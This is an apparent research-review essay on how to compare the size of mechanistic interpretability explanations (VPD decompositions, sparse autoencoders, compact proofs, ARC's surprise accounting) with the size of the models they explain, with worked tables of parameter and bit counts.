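A subcomponent of an attention matrix has 1,536 numbers, and one of an MLP matrix has 3,840. The 9,972 subcomponents in use therefore hold between 15 and 38 million numbers, depending on how many belong to each kind of matrix.

Bushnaq and colleagues give the full breakdown only for attention in the second layer, where 386 subcomponents are in use. That layer's other 462 must belong to its MLP. For the remaining layers, the totals and the limit of 3,072 attention subcomponents per layer narrow the range to 18.8 to 37.4 million.

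| Layer | Subcomponents in use | Numbers they hold | Original weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3,709 | 7.2 to 14.2 million | 7.1 million |
| Second | 848 | 2.4 million | 7.1 million |
| Third | 1,943 | 3.0 to 7.5 million | 7.1 million |
| Fourth | 3,472 | 6.3 to 13.3 million | 7.1 million |
| Total | 9,972 | 18.8 to 37.4 million | 28.3 million |

If the other layers had the same mix as the second, the total would be 27.8 million, almost exactly the number of weights. Under the stricter definition of use, at least once per million tokens, the totals would be roughly a third lower. Either way, the list is about as large as the network, while many published dictionaries are several times larger than their models.

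The second layer's parts take up a third as much space as its weights. Its query matrix uses just 15 subcomponents, which contain 23,040 numbers, compared with 589,824 in the full matrix. This could be real compression, but Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that the decomposition of this layer is "somewhat pathological", because its MLP subcomponents interact unusually often.

The subcomponents don't add up exactly to the original weights, so the method keeps the difference as an extra matrix for each of the 24 weight matrices. The totals also leave out these extra matrices, which contain another 28 million numbers. Omitting them raises the loss only from 2.71 to 2.72, so a reader who accepts a small error can ignore them, but then the parts add up to a slightly different network.

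The list can be longer than the weights even without superposition in parameter space, because it contains two full vectors for each part, however much the vectors have in common.

For a single token, the explanation is much smaller. The 205 important subcomponents hold 0.3 to 0.8 million numbers, about 1% to 3% of the number of weights.

### The network that chooses the parts

The importance network, not the list of subcomponents, specifies which 205 subcomponents matter at a given token. It is a transformer with eight layers of width 2,048, which have about 403 million parameters. The matrix that takes in the language model's activations adds 57 million, and the one that produces an importance for each subcomponent adds 80 million. The total is about 539 million, 19 times the number of weights that VPD splits up.

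Goodfire, the interpretability company where four of the eight researchers work, calls this network an auxiliary model in its *Paper Summary*. There is a good case for leaving it out of the explanation, because the subcomponents add up to roughly the same weights without it, and in principle someone could find the important ones for any text by removing subcomponents and checking the effect. That search would be short to describe but would take a lot of computation to run. The researchers ran such a search for the princess sentence, but they started it from the importance network's predictions.

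When a large network chooses the parts, some of the explanation might lie in its choices. In the lookup table, for instance, the only work is choosing the part that contains the right answer. VPD limits this because the importance network can force a subcomponent to stay on but can't force one to stay off, since the adversary may always switch it back on. But this protection depends on how robust the decomposition is, and a long enough search defeats it.

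The importance network also has access to later words, which the language model does not have at the same position. One key subcomponent responds to words such as "there", but it tends to matter only if a verb such as "is" follows and attends back to that word. A rule for when this subcomponent matters must therefore include what comes next, which is a legitimate reason to give the importance network access to later words.

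Whether to count the importance network's 539 million parameters depends on what the explanation is for. A list of the model's parts doesn't need them. But if the explanation should also show which parts the model uses on a new text, it needs either these parameters, a search that takes a lot of compute, or some simpler rule.

Short labels might eventually supply that rule. The language model Gemini 3.1 Pro labeled 10,000 subcomponents in about eight words each, or roughly 80,000 words in total. If the labels predicted well enough when each subcomponent matters, they could replace the importance network. Some clearly don't. Bushnaq and colleagues found two subcomponents that respond mainly to a token's position near the start of a text, which the labels had missed. A fair test would use only the labels to decide which subcomponents to keep, as Gao and colleagues did with their descriptions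 of latents in GPT-2.

### Rare parts and short descriptions

Counting numbers treats every subcomponent alike, but Bushnaq and colleagues argue that rarely used ones need fewer bits. Storing a number with b bits leaves a rounding error proportional to 2^(−b). If a subcomponent matters on s tokens, the total damage from rounding it is s times the damage on one token. For small errors, the damage on one token grows as some power n of the error, so keeping the total below a fixed limit requires

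b ≥ (log₂ s)/n + constant

The value of n would normally be 2 for a decomposition that reproduces the original predictions almost exactly. A subcomponent that matters on one token in 1,000 then needs about five fewer bits per number than one that matters on every token.

An average subcomponent here matters on about 2% of tokens, which saves 2.8 bits per number. If numbers that always matter need eight bits each, the whole list would take between 98 and 195 million bits, compared with 226 million for the original weights. So the decomposition could take fewer bits than the network even if it contains more numbers. But this estimate assumes that rounding does equal damage in every subcomponent and no damage where a subcomponent is unimportant. It also leaves out the remainder and the importance network.

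Bushnaq and colleagues use the argument to justify an extra penalty during training. One subcomponent that matters on 1,000 tokens has the same total importance as two that matter on 500 each, so separating two unrelated mechanisms doesn't lower the basic penalty. The extra penalty is proportional to s log₂(1 + s), where s is a subcomponent's total importance. This comes to 9,967 for the single subcomponent and 8,969 for the pair, so the extra penalty favors splitting them.

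They concede, however, that a short description of the weights used on an input "is merely a proxy measure" for a short description of the computation. This is because many subcomponents feed the same MLP neurons, which are nonlinear, so the effect of two subcomponents together can differ from the sum of their separate effects. With 205 subcomponents active at a token, there are 20,910 pairs to consider, although many pairs are in matrices too far apart to feed the same neuron. A rough measurement suggested that most of the strong interactions occur within groups of related subcomponents or involve a few subcomponents that interact with almost all the others. If so, a full description of the computation might be manageable, but they have not yet written one.

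Their diagrams of information flow don't provide that account either. A diagram can show that one subcomponent strongly influenced another on a particular sentence, but nobody can calculate the model's output from it without running the model.

### Training weights that people can read

Another approach is to train a network whose own weights are readable, so it needs no separate list of parts. *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (OpenAI, 2025) does this by forcing most of the weights to be zero during training, which leaves each neuron with only a few connections. It then removes everything a given task doesn't need. The remaining circuits are often simple enough to follow by hand.

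At a given size, sparser weights make a model easier to read but less capable, and sparse models take far more compute to train than ordinary ones of similar ability. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers had difficulty keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Training a readable network also doesn't explain an existing one, unless someone can show that the two work in the same way.

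## How should an explanation's size be compared with a model's?

The SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 small has 38 million parameters, uses about 65 of its 24,576 latents on each token, and can't predict words without the rest of GPT-2. Whether it is smaller than the model depends on how size is measured. One way to test a measure of size is to apply it to explanations that explain nothing. If one of them scores well, a good score is little evidence that an SAE explains the model.

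### Four explanations that explain nothing

Suppose the task is to explain GPT-2 small on 300 million tokens of text. None of these candidates would help anyone understand it:

- the network itself, as a list of 124 million weights
- a dictionary with one latent per token, which stores layer 8's activations at that token
- a lookup table with GPT-2's most likely next token at each position in the text
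- a program that reruns GPT-2's training and so produces the same weights again

The training program can be short. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) describes two people who start with identical copies of a model and the same training algorithm. One sends the other the training labels, and both update their copies in the same way, so they end up with the same trained weights without either person sending any weights.

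The labels still take bits. Bushnaq and colleagues split a small language model into subcomponents. The model's training text, about 52 billion tokens, would take more than 200 billion bits to send, while its weights would take about 1 billion at 16 bits each. But a reader who already has the text needs only the code and its settings, which might take up 100 kilobytes (a guess), or 0.8 million bits.

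The table scores the four candidates for a reader who already has all the text. Weights take 32 bits each and activations take 8.

| Measure | Network itself | One latent per token | Lookup table | Rerunning training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 124 million | 230 billion | 300 million | 0 |
| Bits in a fixed code for lists of numbers | 4 billion | 1.8 trillion | 4.7 billion | Not expressible |
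| Active parts per token | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Active parameters per token | 124 million | 768 | 1 | 124 million |
| Connections in a circuit | About 124 million | At least 230 billion | At least 300 million | One or more per training operation |
| Length as a computer program, in bits | 4 billion | 1.8 trillion | 4.7 billion | About 1 million |

Counting active parts is the weakest of these measures. All four candidates score 1, better than the SAE's 65, because nothing limits how much a part contains or how many parts there are. Counting active parameters rules out the whole network, but the lookup table then scores best, with a single number per token. Both counts favor large, specialized lists, so they are useful only alongside the size of the full list.

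Parameter counts ignore precision and anything that isn't a parameter. Someone could pack the model's 124 million weights into the digits of a single parameter, and the program that trains the model has no trained parameters.

Counting bits accounts for precision, but the result depends on the agreed code. The candidate "rerun the training" is excluded only because a code for lists of numbers can't express it. The result also depends on the amount of text. For 200 million tokens, the lookup table would take 3.1 billion bits, fewer than the network.

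Erik Jenner, who had doubted that SAEs shorten anything, tried three formal measures in his exchange with Lee Sharkey and found none of them satisfactory. One was the length of any computer program that approximately outputs the network and its dataset. He thought it very likely that short programs would score better than SAEs on this measure, but acknowledged that the comparison wasn't fair. The measure doesn't account for how long a program takes to run or how much people learn from reading it.

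He also considered counting the parameters in a fixed network of linear maps. He guessed Sharkey would object that such a network doesn't explain the dataset, but he wasn't sure in what sense an SAE does.

Jenner thought the most promising measure was the number of connections in an arithmetic circuit that approximates the network on the dataset. SAEs might do well by this measure if only a few connections between latents matter, but he found it very unclear whether they would beat even the original network, let alone a pruned one. Turner and colleagues later found more useful connections than parameters in their one-layer model, which supports his doubt.

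### Explanations that shorten a proof

Jason Gross had suggested proofs as the measure in the same discussion. If people understand how a network works, they should find it easier to prove that it works well. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the models are right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

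Each proof consists of a calculation on the model's weights, which returns a minimum accuracy, and a short argument that this minimum never exceeds the model's true accuracy. The proof's length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. The calculation can range from running the model on every input, which gives the exact accuracy, to doing nothing, which guarantees only 0%. A good explanation makes it possible to prove a higher minimum with the same number of operations, or the same minimum with fewer.

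All the models work in much the same way. Their single attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number that is one smaller, and copies what it attends to into the output. Gross and colleagues used this account to write 102 proof strategies, and the table gives average results for five of them. The last column is an estimate of how many numbers someone would still have to measure to describe the model's behavior fully, if the proof's assumptions about the model's structure are right.

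| Proof strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1.1 billion |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Also assume the worst about much smaller numbers in the input | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| The same, without the correction described below | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |
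| With the correction, but without multiplying out the attention weights | 2 million | 31.6% | 4,000 |

Checking only the simpler inputs takes about 4 million times less work than running every input, and it lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. Because of how a single attention head averages its inputs, the model is right on a sequence if it is right on all the simpler inputs that use only that sequence's numbers and have the same largest and last numbers.

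The correction shows how knowing about structure improves a guarantee. Suppose a number y, which is either 0 or 1, raises one part of the output by 10y and lowers another by 10y, so the total effect is always 0. A proof that takes the worst case for each part separately uses y = 0 for the first and y = 1 for the second, which gives a minimum of −10. Moving the average effect of y from one part to the other before taking worst cases gives the correct minimum of 0. In the proofs, this doubled the guaranteed accuracy with about the same amount of computation.

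These models have only 8,320 weights. The 95.3% proof leaves about twice that many numbers unexplained, because it multiplies the weight matrices into larger tables and has to consider every entry. This explanation therefore contains more numbers than the network, yet it shortens the proof by a factor of 4 million, because a proof without an explanation has to run the model on every input.

The saving has a limit. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that proving something about a network requires reading its weights, so the least work they can hope for is proportional to the number of weights plus the number of inputs. They came close to this for the MLP in a network that adds two numbers modulo 59. Earlier researchers had described this MLP's inputs and outputs, but had checked the step between them by running all 3,481 pairs of numbers.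 Yip and colleagues found that each neuron computes the area of a thin rectangle under a curve, and that the sum of these areas approximates a known integral. They could then use standard bounds on the error of such approximations instead of checking each pair.

Judging explanations by proof length rules out all four trivial ones. If the explanation is the network itself, checking it still means running the network on every input. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) requires the guarantee to be valid whatever the explanation claims, so a checker can't trust the entries of a lookup table or a list of activations. It has to run the network to confirm them, which saves no computation. Rerunning the training confirms where the weights came from, but not how accurate they are.

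Wu and colleagues used the measure to compare explanations that people had found hard to tell apart. Two earlier teams had studied small networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects, and had proposed different algorithms. Wu and colleagues couldn't get a useful accuracy guarantee from either. They proposed instead that the network stores small sets of vectors that each rearrangement reorders. This explanation let them guarantee at least 95% accuracy for just 45% of the networks, and the check was only three times faster than trying every pair.

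*Evaluating Explanations* treats proof length and tightness as a general test of an explanation's simplicity and accuracy. In practice, the test is hard to apply to larger models because the proof must allow for small errors building up. The attention scores in Gross and colleagues' models come from a product of four matrices, and a single direction accounts for nearly all of the result, so keeping only that direction after multiplying the matrices causes little error. Simplifying each matrix first would take less work, but the proof must then allow for the four errors combining in the worst possible way. That worst case is orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which makes the guarantee worthless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

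Dictionaries could, in principle, spare researchers from writing each proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a proof based on a crosscoder, a dictionary in which each latent has a direction in many layers at once. The proof carries an error bound from layer to layer:

error after a layer ≤ K × error before it + new error

K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If every layer adds an error of 1, the error bound after four layers is 15 for K = 2 and 1,111 for K = 10. For a small model that writes children's stories, the bounds are too loose to guarantee anything about the whole model, but they give some information about a single MLP.

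Some of the new error comes from several latents feeding the same neuron. The proof keeps only the strongest latent at each neuron and treats the rest as error, but in an ordinary crosscoder that latent supplies on average only 30% of the total. An extra training penalty raised this to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy. Two dictionaries of the same size and nearly the same reconstruction error can therefore differ greatly in how useful they are for a proof.

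### Counting what remains surprising

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded Gross and colleagues' work, thinks that proofs are too strict for large networks. A proof has to rule out every way in which a network's parts might combine to cause errors, and it is hard to prove that something has no structure. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, though that is what we would expect if the digits were random. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes assuming that there is no structure beyond what someone has pointed out, and then making a best guess, which new discoveries can overturn. For the models that pick the largest number, ARC's estimates were much closer to the models' true accuracy than the proofs' guarantees were.

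To score such an explanation, ARC adds up two quantities in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The explanation's surprise is the number of things that just happened to work out, such as a gate being one kind when it could have been the other. The remaining surprise measures how unlikely the network's behavior still seems to someone who knows the explanation.

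ARC's example is a logic circuit with eight true-or-false inputs. The inputs feed two halves built from AND, OR and NOT gates, and a final OR gate combines the halves' outputs. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 input combinations.

| What someone has noticed | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
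| The NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each output is as likely to be FALSE as TRUE, so each of the 256 results takes one bit to specify. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, which reduces this to log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.42 bits per result. The NOT gates alone save almost no bits. Together with the matching AND and OR gates, however, they show that the two halves always output opposite values, so one of them is always TRUE.

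The explanation is about half as long as the circuit. Given the circuit's layout, specifying its gates takes 45 yes-or-no choices: 15 between AND and OR, and 30 about whether to include a NOT. The explanation fixes 23 relations and leaves the other 22 choices open because they make no difference to the result. An explanation of one behavior can therefore be smaller than the whole object, even if a full description of the object can't be.

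Surprise accounting also differs from looking for the shortest program with the same outputs. For this circuit, that program is "always print TRUE", which doesn't explain why the circuit always outputs TRUE.

A lookup table for the circuit would take 256 bits, which is no better than having no explanation. But ARC accepts a lookup table when no other explanation has a lower total surprise, which may happen when a network has memorized unrelated facts. ARC judges whether a better explanation might exist by comparing the total surprise with the amount of optimization that produced the behavior. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a shorter explanation.

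The totals depend on what counts as random. If designers of such circuits were known to use an OR as the final gate 90% of the time, noticing it would add 0.15 bits to the total instead of 1. Fair coin flips are a natural choice for a small circuit, but nobody has an equally natural one for the weights of a language model. ARC's accounting is also still partly informal.

Surprise accounting has also been tried only on very small networks. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of models with fewer than 1,500 parameters. ARC describes studying three of them, and it fully understands the smallest but not the largest. It uses surprise accounting to decide whether it fully understands a model. But for practical purposes, ARC treats an explanation as a way of estimating the model's loss from its weights, and compares the estimate's error with the error from running the model on random inputs using the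 same amount of computation.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports a method that wins this comparison for wide networks with random weights. It calculates how each layer transforms the whole distribution of inputs, without running the network on any particular input. The paper conjectures that such a method can match any other way of estimating a network's performance if it is also given the training history. If so, it could estimate, for example, how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play. So far, though, the reported success is on untrained networks, where assuming a lack of structure should work best.

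### When the reader already has the network

Description length usually measures how many bits it takes to send something to a person who doesn't have it. Interpretability researchers already have all the network's weights but don't know what they mean. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms et al., 2026) therefore measures how many bits it takes to communicate what the network does in terms that people understand.

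The total size is the complexity of the explanation plus the bits needed to correct its errors. Researchers working with noisy data have to balance the two, because they can't tell which errors are noise. When the network is known, they can measure every error directly, so Gauderis and colleagues fix the largest acceptable error and look for the simplest explanation within it. This limit applies to each part of the network as well as to the final output, so a reader must be able to use each part's explanation to work out roughly what that part computes. Describing a part as "a mathematical function" would be true but would fail this test.

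An explanation's complexity depends on the reader, so nobody can measure it directly. Gauderis and colleagues show that it is at most the number of bits needed to list the network's parts and how they connect, plus the number needed to relate those parts to human concepts. Splitting the network into different parts lowers this total only if one number falls by more than the other rises.

One worked example is a linear classifier that recognizes two animals and two colors from 64 input features. Each parameter counts as 8 bits, and each component or connection counts as 16.

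| How the classifier is split up | Parameters | Components and connections | Representation cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One matrix | 256 | 3 | 2,096 |
| Three matrices, with the color path also reading the animal path | 208 | 10 | 1,824 |
| Three matrices, with separate paths | 200 | 9 | 1,744 |

Separating the paths makes the description shorter and easier to read, but the same code allows an even shorter one. The animal path consists of two matrices in a row, and multiplying them together leaves 128 parameters and 7 components and connections in total, for 1,136 bits. This version computes the same outputs but omits an intermediate step in the original classifier, so the shortest description of a function does not necessarily describe how a particular network computes it.

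Nobody has quantified the effort of interpretation, even in this example. Gauderis and colleagues suggest a code that gives shorter descriptions to parts people are likely to understand, such as sparse ones, so that any saving in bits also counts as a gain in interpretability. This makes explicit, but does not test, the assumption that such parts are easier to understand. Bushnaq and colleagues also regard finding a general measure of how simple a part's computation is as an open problem.

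By this measure, a large dictionary can still be worth including, but only if it makes the rest of the explanation much shorter. The encoder and decoder of the layer-8 SAE take about 300 million bits at 8 bits per number. To justify adding them, the SAE would have to shorten the rest of the layer's explanation by at least that much, which is about 25 million words at 12 bits per word.

If any program counts as a description, an SAE can be described by a short program that retrains it, provided the reader has GPT-2 and the training text. The labels would still have to be sent, and these take about 3 million bits at ten words per latent. But this approach replaces most of the bits with computing time, and the same rule would allow GPT-2 to be described by a program that reruns its training.

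### Conditions for a fair comparison

The failures of these measures suggest five conditions:

1. Both sizes should refer to the same object. A network, its activations on a text and one of its behaviors are different objects. The 23-bit explanation covers one fact about a 45-bit circuit, and an SAE covers the states of one layer.
2. Both descriptions should have the same error, measured in the same place, whether that is a layer's activations or the final predictions. It would be better to compare whole curves of size against error. Bushnaq and colleagues propose a single decomposition that can provide anything from a short, rough description to a complete one.
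3. Sizes should be in bits, at the lowest precision that keeps the error within the limit, and in a code chosen beforehand. Otherwise, people can hide information in extra digits or in the code.
4. The total should include everything a reader needs to use the explanation on a new text: encoders, labels, corrections for what is missing, and any network that selects the active parts, such as VPD's importance network.
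5. The baseline should be a compressed network. Developers can remove weights (pruning), store them with fewer bits (quantization) or train a smaller network to imitate the original (distillation). An explanation that is allowed to make errors should compete with a network that is allowed the same errors.

The table applies these conditions to the layer-8 SAE, with 8 bits for every stored number.

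| What a reader needs | Bits |
|---|---|
| Decoder | 151 million |
| Encoder | 151 million |
| Labels of ten words per latent | About 3 million |
| Correction for the 7.4% of variation that the SAE misses | Depends on the error allowed |
| GPT-2, to compute the activations and turn them into predictions | 1 billion |

The SAE only adds to the length of a description of GPT-2's behavior, because a reader still needs GPT-2. The proper baseline is probably smaller than GPT-2 at 8 bits per weight. GPT-2 would take 0.5 billion bits at 4 bits per weight, but the comparison doesn't include its loss at that precision. It also doesn't include the size of the smallest pruned or distilled version with a loss of 3.45, the same as GPT-2's loss with the SAE in place.

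For a reader who already has GPT-2, the last row counts as zero bits. The 305 million bits for the SAE and its labels are then compared with the size of another labeled description of the same layer, such as one based on its original activations or on a much smaller dictionary. The most important missing figure is how well GPT-2 predicts text when the labels alone determine each latent's activity. Gao and colleagues ran a similar test on their own GPT-2 SAEs and got poor results, but this SAE and the alternatives still need to be tested. The precision that the dictionary needs is also unknown, since 8 bits is only an assumption. To extend the comparison from one layer to the whole network, researchers would also need the loss with all twelve SAEs in place at once.
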